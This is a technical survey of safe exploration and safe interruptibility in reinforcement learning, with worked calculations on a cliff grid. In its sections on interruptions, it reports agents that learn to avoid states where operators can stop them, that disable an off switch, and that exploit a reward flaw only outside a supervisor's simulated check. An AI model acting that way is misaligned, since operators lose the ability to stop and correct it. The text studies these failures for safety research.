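In the edge cell from the earlier examples, the five actions are worth −3, −4, −5, −5 and −106. With β = 1, the agent takes them with probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8%, 8% and 10^−45. On a ridge with a drop on both sides, both fatal steps would be about this rare, and nobody would have to tell the agent that there are two. This flexibility attracts Åslund and colleagues to exploring by value.

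### The schedule β = ln n / C

For the agent to become greedy, β must go to infinity, but it must do so slowly enough to satisfy the divergence condition. Singh and colleagues derive a suitable rate. Let C be the gap between the highest and the lowest estimate in the state. The odds of the worst action against the best are then e^(−βC), and setting them equal to 1/n gives

β = ln n / C,

where n is the visit count of the state. No term in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is larger than the best action's term, so with m actions every action has a probability of at least 1/(mn). These probabilities have an infinite sum. The estimates stay bounded if the rewards do, so C is bounded too, and β goes to infinity as n grows. The schedule is therefore GLIE.

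The agent can read C from its own table, and the worst action has odds of 1/n whatever its value is. For an action that is g points worse than the best, the odds are

e^(−g · ln n / C) = n^(−g/C).

Beside a cliff, this exponent can make the odds of slightly worse actions fall very slowly. If C = 100, an action 1 point worse than the best has odds of n^(−0.01), which is still 0.87 at the millionth visit and falls to 0.01 only after 10^200 visits.

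In the edge cell, C is 103. At the millionth visit, the agent takes the best action only 29% of the time, and the three harmless alternatives 26%, 22% and 22% of the time. It steps off the cliff with probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the table is correct throughout, we calculate about four expected falls in this cell over the million visits. The schedule is therefore quite safe, but apart from avoiding the cliff, the agent still moves almost at random.

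A larger penalty makes this worse. With C = 1,000, the odds of the harmless mistake at the millionth visit are 0.986. In an interior cell where the largest gap is 2 points, a 1-point mistake has odds of 0.001 after as many visits. So the agent becomes greedy most slowly in states where something dangerous can happen.

The schedule also delays Sarsa, whose estimates can become correct only as the effect of exploration on its targets fades. In the edge cell, exploration still lowers the average target by about 1 point after a million visits. Under ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.5/n, which satisfies the same convergence theorem, the reduction after a million visits is about 0.00001 points.

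### What later work found about Boltzmann schedules

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) studies these schedules in bandit problems, which have only one state. It measures performance by regret, the expected reward the agent loses compared with always taking the best action. In its version of Boltzmann exploration, β depends only on the time step t, and the agent estimates each action's value by its average reward so far. The paper proves that no schedule in which β only rises gives near-optimal regret in all such problems.

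If the best action is better than the alternative by Δ, even an agent that knows both values exactly tries the worse action too often unless β grows at least as fast as about ln t / Δ. For Δ = 0.1, this is 10 ln t. But a schedule that stays above 2 ln t from the start can make the agent permanently stop choosing the best action.

Their example has one action that always pays 0.5 and another that pays 1 slightly more than half of the time and otherwise 0. If the second action pays 0 on its first trial, its estimate falls 0.5 below the first action's. With β = c ln t, its odds of being chosen at step t are t^(−c/2), which have a finite sum over t if c is greater than 2. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent then has a positive probability of never trying the better action again. The schedule of Singh and colleagues is exactly at this threshold, because C = 0.5 gives β = 2 ln t.

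Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also consider that schedule. They accept that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, but note that it is easy to construct problems where the regret grows at least as fast as T^(1−α), for any small α. In the cliff example, for instance, an action with 1% of the largest gap has odds of n^(−0.01), so the number of times the agent takes it grows like T^0.99.

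They trace the weakness to Boltzmann exploration ignoring how uncertain each estimate is. Boltzmann exploration is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every estimate and taking the action with the highest result. The noise normally has the same scale for all actions. They instead set the scale for each action to a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action, so a single bad result cannot rule out an action for long.

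This remedy may suit dangerous actions too. Apart from the loss from about one trial, the bound on the loss from an action is roughly proportional to (ln T)²/Δ, so this part of the bound shrinks as the action gets worse. However, the result covers only problems with one state, and the scale of the noise should match the randomness of the rewards. A rare disaster makes the rewards much more random, and the designer may not know about it in advance.

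Other papers change Boltzmann exploration differently. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) adds a small amount of exploration that ignores the estimates, and its regret bounds require this addition. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) keeps the Boltzmann formula but replaces the average rewards with weights that the agent adjusts after each trial.

For problems with many states, *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives what it describes as the first regret bound for ordinary Q-learning with discounting. (The first author is Rahul Singh, not the Satinder Singh of the 2000 paper.) The bound for Boltzmann exploration with rising β depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. If the gap is small, the bound grows almost as fast as the number of steps N, so it allows the agent to keep losing reward at a nearly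 constant rate.

Mixing Boltzmann exploration with a uniform random choice whose probability shrinks over time gives a bound of about N^0.9 for any gap. The bound doesn't depend on the gap because the uniform part gives every action the same minimum probability. That includes dangerous actions, so the agent again makes the trials that exploring by value was supposed to avoid.

### Why a fixed β can have two solutions

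An agent that must stay unpredictable forever needs a β that stays finite. With a constant β of 1, it would almost never step off the cliff but would still often take harmless detours. But the convergence proof for rank-based exploration does not carry over, because it requires the weighted average to be a non-expansion and the Boltzmann average is not one.

With β = 1, an agent choosing between actions with values 0 and −2 takes the worse one with probability 0.12, so the average value is −0.24. If the better action's value rises by 1 and the other's falls by 1, to 1 and −3, the worse action's probability drops to 0.018 and the average becomes 0.93. The average has risen by 1.17, although neither value moved by more than 1. Even after discounting with γ = 0.9, the difference is 1.05, so an update can enlarge an error. Rank-based exploration would have kept the probabilities the same, but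 here the larger gap makes the agent choose the better action more often, which raises the average further.

This feedback can produce two stable solutions, as in a small example of our own. In a single state, the agent can stop, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or continue, which brings a reward of 0.2 and leaves it in the same state. Let γ = 0.98 and β = 1. The value x of continuing must satisfy

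x = 0.2 + 0.98 · x / (1 + e^(−x)).

One solution is x ≈ 0.52. An agent with this estimate stops on 37% of its visits, so often that continuing really is worth only 0.52. Another solution is x ≈ 9.98. An agent with this estimate almost never stops, so continuing really is worth nearly 10. A third solution, near 3, is unstable. Without noise, an estimate that starts below it ends at 0.52, and one that starts above it ends at 9.98.

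*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives the first known example of this kind. The example has two actions and two states, one of which ends the episode, with γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55. Repeated updates with a known model have two fixed points, and Sarsa's estimates keep jumping between them. The Sarsa agent used a constant learning rate of 0.1, which keeps the estimates noisy. With a shrinking learning rate, the estimates might well settle at one of the two points, but which one would depend on chance.

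The problem seems to be uncommon. When Asadi and Littman generated 200 random environments, they found more than one fixed point in three of them, and in eight the updates did not finish within 1,000 rounds. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that neural-network agents achieved higher test scores when a Boltzmann average replaced the maximum in their targets, though it acknowledges that this average lacks the usual convergence guarantee.

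Åslund and colleagues go further and claim that Boltzmann exploration meets their requirements only if it ends up either greedy or completely random. This claim is too strong, because an average can have a unique solution without being a non-expansion. With two actions, we calculate that the Boltzmann average changes by at most 1.2 times the largest change in the values, whatever β is. Discounting therefore shrinks the errors if γ is below about 0.83. There is no such guarantee for the values of γ near 1 that designers often use.

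### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman replace the Boltzmann average with an operation they call mellowmax. For m values x_1, …, x_m and a parameter ω > 0, it is

mm(x) = (1/ω) · ln[ (e^(ωx_1) + … + e^(ωx_m)) / m ].

For large ω, the highest value dominates the sum and mellowmax approaches the maximum. As ω goes to 0, it approaches the plain average.

Mellowmax is a non-expansion. If no value rises by more than d, each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ωd), so their average does too. Taking the logarithm and dividing by ω shows that mellowmax rises by at most d. The same argument bounds a decrease. Because mellowmax is a non-expansion, the equation for the Q-values has exactly one solution.

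The mellowmax formula gives a value for the state but no probabilities for the actions. Asadi and Littman therefore look for probabilities under which the agent's average value equals the mellowmax value. Many sets of probabilities do this, and they pick the one with the highest entropy, the most evenly spread. These probabilities have the Boltzmann form, but β now depends on the estimates, and the agent must solve an equation in each state to find it.

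A unique solution can still be a poor one. In the example with stopping and continuing, mellowmax with ω = 1 gives continuing a value of about 0.44, and the agent stops on 45% of its visits. With ω = 5, the value of continuing rises to about 3.2, and the agent stops on about 4% of its visits.

In Asadi and Littman's tests on a simulated taxi that collects several passengers, Sarsa did about as well with mellowmax as with Boltzmann exploration. Both earned much more reward than ε-greedy, which rarely delivered all the passengers.

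### The hybrid of ranking and mellowmax

Pure mellowmax spreads its non-greedy choices more evenly only if the designer lowers ω, which also makes the greedy action less likely. Åslund and colleagues separate the two by giving the top-ranked action a fixed probability T(1) and applying mellowmax to the others. If Q_(i) is the i-th largest estimate in a state with m actions, the state's value is

T(1) · Q_(1) + (1 − T(1)) · (1/ω) · ln[ (e^(ωQ_(2)) + … + e^(ωQ_(m))) / (m − 1) ].

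Both parts are non-expansions, so their weighted average is one too. The agent takes the top action with probability T(1) and distributes the remaining probability according to the Boltzmann formula. It chooses β so that the average value of its non-greedy choices equals the mellowmax term.

The division by m − 1 is essential. The definition in Åslund's thesis omits it, although a later proof there uses it. Suppose the four non-greedy actions are all worth −4 and ω = 1. Without the division, the second term is −4 + ln 4, or about −2.6. The average value of these actions is −4 however they are weighted, so no probabilities could produce −2.6.

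Because β stays finite, every action keeps a positive probability. The preprint therefore claims only that the agent takes unsafe actions with "negligible probability" if their rewards are low enough. The thesis calls an agent "completely" safe if φ_t tends to zero, which is the condition for being safe in the limit, and "practically" safe if the designer can bring the limit of φ_t as close to zero as desired by changing the rewards. Rank-based exploration can be completely safe, while the hybrid is meant to be practically safe without requiring a count of unsafe actions.

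Both proofs rely on the Boltzmann formula. In this method, β depends on the estimates, including the estimate for the unsafe action, and a larger penalty can lower β. If β were fixed, the probability of an unsafe action would fall exponentially as the penalty grew, so a moderately large penalty would make accidents practically impossible.

### How the fall probability depends on the penalty

The start cell of the cliff grid is a good test. The best action there is north. The cell is in a corner, so staying put, moving west and moving south all leave the agent where it is and have exactly the same value, v. Moving east takes the agent off the cliff, which also returns it to the start, but with a reward of −100 instead of −1. Moving east is therefore worth v − D, where D = −1 − (−100) = 99.

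The following derivation is our own. For these four non-greedy actions, the mellowmax term is

(1/ω) · ln[ (3e^(ωv) + e^(ω(v − D))) / 4 ] = v − (1/ω) · ln[ 4 / (3 + e^(−ωD)) ].

Let q be the share of the agent's non-greedy choices that go to the fatal step. The average value of these choices is v − qD, and it must equal the mellowmax term. This gives

q = ln[ 4 / (3 + e^(−ωD)) ] / (ωD) ≈ ln(4/3) / (ωD) ≈ 0.29 / (ωD).

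The approximation holds once ωD is larger than about 5. In the exact formula, q approaches 1/4 as D goes to 0, as it should for four equally good actions.

The fatal step's share therefore falls only in proportion to 1/D. The table shows the result for T(1) = 0.85 and ω = 1. Its last column shows the result if β stayed at its first value, as the proofs assume.

| Penalty for a fall | β | Chance of a fall per visit | Expected loss per visit, in points | Chance of a fall if β stayed at 0.048 |
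|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.043 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.0071 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.043 | 1 in 10^22 |
| 10,000 | 0.00094 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.043 | 1 in 10^209 |

The expected loss stays the same because the agent falls a tenth as often when each fall counts ten times as much. If the penalty measures the true harm of a fall, the method accepts the same expected harm however bad a fall is. A designer can cut the expected harm to a tenth by exaggerating the penalty tenfold, but bringing the chance of a fall below one in a million would take a penalty of about 43,000.

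Such penalties also make learning noisier. When a Sarsa agent arrives in the start cell, the small chance that it steps off the cliff next adds random variation to its target. This variation has a standard deviation of about 2 points with a penalty of 100 and about 20 with a penalty of 10,000.

### When harmless actions have different values

The probability can fall much faster in other cells. The mellowmax term sets how far the average value of the non-greedy choices must be below the best of them. In the start cell, the three harmless actions are equally good, so only the fatal step can lower the average. In cells where the harmless actions differ in value, the worse ones can provide some or all of the required difference.

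In the edge cell, the non-greedy actions are worth −4, −5, −5 and −106. With ω = 1, the average must be about 0.83 points below −4. Choosing evenly among the three harmless actions would lower it by only 0.67 points, so the agent must sometimes take the fatal step. It does so on about 1 visit in 3,800, and the probability again falls like 1/D for larger penalties.

With ω = 2, the average has to be only 0.57 points below −4. The harmless actions alone can lower it that far, so as the penalty grows, β no longer tends to zero and the probability of the fatal step falls exponentially. At the current penalty, that probability is already about 1 in 10^19. We estimate that the change between the two cases occurs at ω ≈ 1.55 in this cell.

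The start cell has no such threshold, because its harmless non-greedy actions are equal at any ω. Since φ_t is the largest value over all states, it still falls only like 1/D on the cliff grid, however safe the edge cells become.

The thesis's conclusion nevertheless survives the error in its proof. Suppose the top-ranked action and at least one other action are safe, and every unsafe action is worth at least D points less than the best non-greedy action. Then the mean constraint limits the unsafe actions' total probability to at most

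(1 − T(1)) · ln(m − 1) / (ωD).

This goes to zero as D grows, so the agent is practically safe in the thesis's sense. The bound holds for any number of unsafe actions as long as two safe ones remain, which is the method's main advantage over ranking. On the ridge with two drops, suppose the two harmless non-greedy actions are equally good and each drop is 100 points worse. With ω = 1 and T(1) = 0.85, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of falling per visit, or about 1% over ten cells. The rank-based agent whose designer allowed for only one unsafe action had about a 40% chance of falling on the same ridge.

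The designer still has to choose ω, and the method's two aims conflict in that choice. The thesis recommends a small ω because it spreads the non-greedy choices more evenly, which makes the agent harder to predict. But in the start cell, halving ω doubles the probability of a fall. As ω grows without limit, that probability goes to zero, but in a state with a single best non-greedy action, the agent ends up choosing only between its two best actions, which makes it easier to predict.

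## Interruptions that override dangerous actions

Exploring by rank or by value makes a dangerous action rare only if the agent's estimates are right. An operator or a fixed rule can replace the agent's action wherever there is danger, regardless of those estimates. On the cliff grid, for example, a rule could move the agent north whenever it is in an edge cell.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe an interruption scheme with three parts:

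- The initiation function I(s) gives the probability that someone or something calls for an interruption in state s.
- The interruption policy π_INT gives the action to take instead.
- The override probability θ is the chance that the agent obeys the call.

Together they give the probability of each action:

P(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the base policy, which the agent follows when nobody interrupts it. The override probability θ is part of the agent and does not depend on the operator's attentiveness. At θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one button press in ten by design.

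If the replacement action is safe, the total probability of unsafe actions in a state is at most 1 − θ · I(s). So if I(s) = 1 in every dangerous state, the agent is safe in the limit as θ approaches 1, even if it ranks a dangerous action first. The designer has to know which states are dangerous and which action is safe in each, but doesn't need a large penalty or a count of unsafe actions.

### Why the override has to fail at first

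If θ = 1 from the start, the agent never tries any action other than the imposed one in the interrupted states, so it never corrects its estimates for those states. This is a drawback of what would otherwise seem the safest choice.

On the cliff grid, this can leave a Q-learning agent stuck. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the rule always moves the agent north from an edge cell. The estimates for the other four actions there stay at 0, so Q-learning values the edge cell at 0. In the row above, stepping down into the edge cell then has an estimated value of −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, while moving east has an estimated value of about −1.9. The agent therefore keeps stepping down, and the rule keeps moving it back up. The agent never falls from an edge cell, but it can reach the goal only by exploring, and further training does not correct the error.

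Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise towards it. The agent sometimes takes its own chosen action despite the call to interrupt, and this has to happen often enough for infinite exploration.

### The joint schedule

In the worst case, the operator calls for an interruption at every visit to a state. The agent then takes a particular non-greedy action only if the override fails and the agent also explores. With m actions, visit count n, ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1, every action has a probability of at least

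(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn).

These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the probabilities of exploration and of override failure both shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², which has a finite sum.

The next table applies this to a state with five actions and a call to interrupt at every visit. The counts are for one action that is neither the greedy action nor the replacement.

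| Exploration ε | Chance that the override fails | Probability of the action at visit n | Expected trials in a million visits | Expected trials over unlimited visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/√n | no override used | 0.1/√n | about 200 | infinite |
| 0.5/√n | 0.5/√n | 0.05/n | about 0.7 | infinite |
| 0.5/n | 0.5/n | 0.05/n² | about 0.08 | about 0.08 |
| 0.5, fixed | 0.5/n | 0.05/n | about 0.7 | infinite |

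The override reduces the expected number of falls in an edge cell from about 200 to less than one, but it reduces trials of harmless actions just as much. With both rates at 0.5/n, there is a 92% chance that the agent never tries the action.

Exploration and override failures don't have to shrink at the same rate. If exploration shrinks like 1/n^a and override failures like 1/n^b, the sum of their products is infinite whenever a + b is at most 1. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the override probability can rise faster than in their schedule. By this calculation it can, but only if exploration shrinks more slowly.

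They also give a schedule that uses the time step t for the whole agent, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t. The agent may need a fixed number of uninterrupted exploratory steps to reach a state. The probability of such a sequence is a power of 1/log t, and any fixed power has an infinite sum over t. But the override improves very slowly. With c′ = 1, it still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps and 5% after a billion.

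### A faster schedule for agents that keep exploring

If exploration never fades, the probability that an override fails can shrink in proportion to 1/n, as in the last row of the table. At the millionth visit, the override fails once in two million calls, compared with once in 2,000 under the joint schedule. Over the million visits, the agent ignores about 7 calls instead of about 1,000.

Åslund and colleagues state this result for any base policy that never gives an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but that condition is too weak. In the rank-based example with limits of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the fifth rank has a probability of 0.1/√n, which is never zero. Multiplying this by an override failure rate of 0.5/n gives 0.05/n^1.5, which has a finite sum of about 0.13, so the agent would probably never try an action that stays in that rank.

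The faster schedule requires the base policy to give every action at least a fixed positive probability. Fixed ε-greedy exploration meets this condition, and so does the hybrid of ranking and mellowmax if its parameters stay finite. A rank-based agent with a zero limit does not, so it needs the slower schedule, in which overrides fail with probability c′/√n.

Interruptions make fixed ε-greedy exploration more useful than it seemed earlier. If an interruption rule covers every dangerous state, the agent can keep exploring elsewhere and still be safe in the limit. But in the dangerous states the agent ends up following the interruption policy, so an adversary can predict its actions there unless that policy is random.

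### What safe interruptibility means

Interruptions can also change the behavior the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry in boxes from outside. Carrying boxes in is more important and brings a larger reward. But it rains half of the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has an incentive to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to go out.

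An agent is safely interruptible if its base policy becomes optimal for the task without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong require this for every initiation function and interruption policy, under some schedule in which θ tends to 1. The strong version of the definition requires the difference in value between the base policy and the optimal policy to tend to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the difference's average over time.

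The definition compares both policies from the situation the learning agent has reached, so it also applies where mistakes are permanent. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But safe interruptibility does not guarantee that an agent will avoid accidents. An agent that has already wrecked itself can meet the definition, because the optimal policy would start from the same wrecked state.

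### Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning is safely interruptible under the joint schedule because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent or the operator does there. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value the entry approaches. As before, the learning rates must follow the count of each action. The agent must also credit each reward to the action it actually carried out.

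Ordinary Sarsa uses the next action the agent carries out, even if the operator imposed it. As θ approaches 1, a state where the operator always intervenes becomes worth only as much as the replacement action.

Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to the second state. The agent can earn another 1 in the second state, but an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

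If the override probability is at least 0.5, the first choice is worth less than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75,

even if every reward from the third step on is 1. Sarsa therefore learns to choose b and stays out of the state where the operator can interrupt it. It would continue to do so after the interruptions stopped, and lose 0.2 points of value compared with the optimal policy.

### One update in an interrupted cell

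Orseau and Armstrong propose Safe-Sarsa as a remedy. It draws the next action for its update target from the base policy, even if the operator makes the agent do something else.

The update example from the first section shows the difference. The agent walks east from one edge cell, s, to the next, s′. Its old estimate for this step is −4, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The rule now interrupts the agent in s′ and moves it north. The agent's estimates in s′ are −3 for east and −5 for north.

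Sarsa uses the estimate for north. The target is −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, so the entry falls from −4 to −4.75.

Safe-Sarsa draws an action from its own ε-greedy policy, usually east. When it draws east, the target is −3.7 and the entry rises to −3.85, as it would without the interruption. The agent still moves north, and both algorithms use the result of that move to update the entry for north in s′.

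Safe-Sarsa still takes its own exploration into account. It occasionally draws south as an action, which lowers the Q-value as much as a real step off the cliff would, although the agent doesn't fall. If exploration fades, this effect disappears and Safe-Sarsa converges to the optimal Q-values.

Ordinary Sarsa can also come to rely on interruptions. If the rule moved the agent east along the edge instead of north, the target would always be −3.7. The values would not reflect the falls that the agent's own exploration would cause, so Sarsa would be less likely to learn the detour. If the rule were removed while ε was still large, the agent would walk along the edge unprotected.

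Ignoring interruptions has a drawback too. In the row above the edge, moving east and stepping down leave the agent equally far from the goal, so a fully trained Q-learning agent values the two moves equally. Each time it steps down, the rule moves it back up, which adds two steps to the trip. Ordinary Sarsa learns to avoid these extra steps.

### Which next action the target uses

Leike and colleagues suggested that Q-learning ignores such changes to its actions because it is off-policy, while Sarsa responds to them because it is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) dispute this explanation in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their "Virtual Sarsa", which matches Safe-Sarsa, is on-policy in the sense that it learns from actions drawn from its current policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Whether an algorithm responds to the changes depends on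 whether its target uses the action that the policy would choose or the one that the agent carries out.

"Safe Exploration in the Limit with Q-Learning and Sarsa" also extends the Q-learning result to any rule for changing actions, including one that inspects the agent's whole policy. The agent must still try every action infinitely often, and ε-greedy exploration does not ensure this if the rule always blocks some actions.

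In one test, an agent can do a task in reality or in a simulation. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for one extra point. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each behaved the same way every time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw outside the simulation, and the supervisor stopped them. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. An evolutionary method, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward, behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw outside it. Langlois and Everitt consider the outcome for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa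 arguably the best, despite its low reward, because it shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

"Safe Exploration in the Limit with Q-Learning and Sarsa" also used small versions of two environments by Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent disables an off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa usually left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolutionary method disabled it. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa alternated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

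In the second environment, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later actions random. The results were reversed, with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drinking the whisky and the other two avoiding it. An agent that ignores an operator's changes to its actions also ignores changes caused by damage to itself. The designer can avoid this by recording the action the agent intended instead of the one it carried out, so that the damage counts as part of the environment. But that requires treating damage and interruptions differently in the agent's data.

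*Parenting* (2019) instead trains the agent on human preferences between recorded clips of behaviour. In a grid where pressing a button removed the risk of interruption, the trained agent never pressed it in 100 trials. The agent loses no reward when an interruption ends an episode early. The method assumes that the human never prefers a clip in which the agent avoids interruption.

### Several agents learning together

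When several agents learn together, interrupting one can affect what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam no longer dares to brake even though he still can.

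With several learners, there may be no single optimal policy to converge to, so the paper replaces optimality with two conditions, which it calls dynamic safe interruptibility. First, the agents must achieve infinite exploration under some schedule in which θ tends to 1. Second, given the current Q-values, state and actions, the probabilities for the next Q-values must not depend on θ.

Q-learning agents that observe one another's actions meet both conditions if exploration decreases slowly enough. They store a value for each combination of actions, so an interruption changes which combination occurs but not its value.

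Agents that see only their own actions fail the second condition. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. Both have settled on 0, with ε = 0.1, so choosing 0 earns the first agent an average of 0.95 points. An operator then starts overriding the second agent with probability 0.9, forcing it to choose 1. Choosing 0 now earns the first agent an average of only 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 points, so it learns to switch to 1.

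The remedy is to signal every interruption to all agents and have them discard the interrupted steps. This works because the decision to interrupt does not depend on the step's outcome. If the agents instead discarded every step that ended in a fall, they would never learn that falls happen.

For m agents (m here counts agents, not actions), the paper proposes ε = c/n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′/n^(1/m). These rates are too fast. A combination in which every agent must both escape the override and explore has a probability of the order of

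(1/n^(1/m))^m × (1/n^(1/m))^m = 1/n²,

although the printed proof gives 1/n. For a single agent, the formula becomes the pair of 1/n rates that fails in the table above. Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) in both exponents corrects the error and gives Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for m = 1. The paper's alternative schedule, with rates of 1/log t, also works.

The corrected rates are very slow for large groups. With ten agents and c′ = 1, each agent still ignores half of all calls at the millionth visit. The paper notes that its schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster schedules may be enough in practice. The published version adds that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate.

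### What an override cannot cover

An override protects the agent only when someone recognises the danger. If an operator misses one dangerous moment in a hundred, I(s) is 0.99, and the agent follows its own policy on at least 1% of visits, no matter how high θ gets. With ε fixed at 0.1 and five actions, it would step off the cliff on at least 0.02% of its visits to an edge cell.

The operator may also be unable to interrupt the agent in some states. Orseau and Armstrong's scheme allows an interruption in any state, but Åslund and colleagues point out that a signal may arrive too late or an adversary may manipulate the operator. They therefore combine overrides with rank-based exploration or the hybrid, so that the agent also limits its own unsafe actions where nobody can stop it.

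The deliberate failures are hardest to accept early in training. With c′ = 0.5, the agent ignores half of the calls at the first visit to a state, 16% at the tenth and 5% at the hundredth. A designer who cannot tolerate even one accident would need a blocking rule that never fails, but then the agent could not learn about the blocked actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly and strictly, to mean that operators can safely stop an agent at any point. An agent that follows the joint schedule does not meet that standard during training.

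Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the problem of scheduled interruptions. An agent that knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. should prepare its work for the break, but an agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to do so.

An interruption that prevents one accident can make another more likely afterwards. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies use a memory of past observations. During an override, this memory keeps changing in response to manoeuvres the policy did not choose. The drones were more likely to collide after they regained control. The best of three redesigned memories reduced these collisions by 74% compared with the standard memory, without making uninterrupted flights worse. An agent with a lookup table does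 not have this problem, because its choice depends only on the current state.

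## Limiting dangerous trials to a finite number, or to none

An agent that satisfies the divergence condition never stops having accidents, and interruptions only make them rarer. The agent needs infinitely many trials to learn the exact value of every action. But to avoid stepping off a cliff, it only has to learn that the step is dangerous, and a finite number of trials may be enough for that.

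### Why comparing rewards takes endless trials

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, studied agents that choose repeatedly among the same actions in a single state. They call an agent uniformly good if its expected total loss after n visits grows more slowly than any positive power of n, whatever the actions' true rewards are. Such an agent must try every inferior action at least about (ln n)/D times on average, where D measures how clearly each trial separates the action from the best one. If the inferior action succeeds with probability p and the best one with probability q, then

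D = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

For example, suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 1 if its parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise. On the main road, 95% of parcels arrive on time and the rest are harmlessly late. On a short cut, 80% arrive on time, and the other 20% of trips damage the robot. D is then about 0.14, so a uniformly good robot takes the short cut about 7.2 × ln n times in n trips. That is about 99 times in a million trips and 148 times in a billion, and a fifth of those short-cut trips damage the robot.

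The robot has to keep trying the short cut because it cannot rule out that the short cut is the better route and that its bad results so far were due to chance. If the short cut were slightly better than the main road, N trials would still look this bad with probability about e^(−DN). A uniformly good robot must keep this probability down to about 1/n at the n-th visit, so N has to grow like (ln n)/D.

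The schedule 0.1/n leads to only about 0.1 × ln n trials, far fewer than the bound requires. This is possible because an agent with this schedule is not uniformly good. If its initial estimate for the best action is too low, the chance that it has not tried that action by visit n shrinks only like n^(−0.1), so its expected loss can grow like n^0.9.

### Dropping an action after its first accident

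Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, give the agent a second signal. After each action, the environment reports separately from the reward whether there was any damage. In the strictest version, an action counts as unsafe if it can cause damage at all. For a single state, the method has three steps:

1. The agent puts all actions on a list of candidates.
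2. At each visit, it picks an action from the list at random, and every action on the list has at least a fixed share of the probability.
3. If the action causes damage, the agent removes it from the list for good.

A safe action never causes damage, so the agent never removes one from its list. An unsafe action that causes damage with probability μ stays on the list for 1/μ trials on average. For the short cut, μ is 0.2, so the average is five trials. The chance that the robot gets through k trials undamaged is 0.8^k, which is 5.5% for 13 trials and 4.4% for 14. The robot therefore needs 14 trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the danger.

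| Chance of damage per trial | Expected trials until removal | Trials for a 95% chance of detection | Accidents from this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 |

These numbers do not grow with the number of visits. This does not contradict Lai and Robbins, because their bound depends on how easily the agent could mistake an inferior action for the best one. When the robot sees only rewards, a lost parcel is never conclusive, because it can happen on either route. A damage signal is conclusive because a safe action cannot produce one. In the formula, q is the chance that a safe action causes no damage, which is 1, so D becomes infinite and the logarithmic term disappears. To find the best action, the robot must still compare the remaining ones forever, but those trials are harmless.

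The result depends on a damage sensor that never gives a false alarm. If the sensor wrongly reports damage once in 10,000 trials, the robot loses a safe action after about 10,000 uses on average. A robot that mostly acts greedily would probably lose its best action first.

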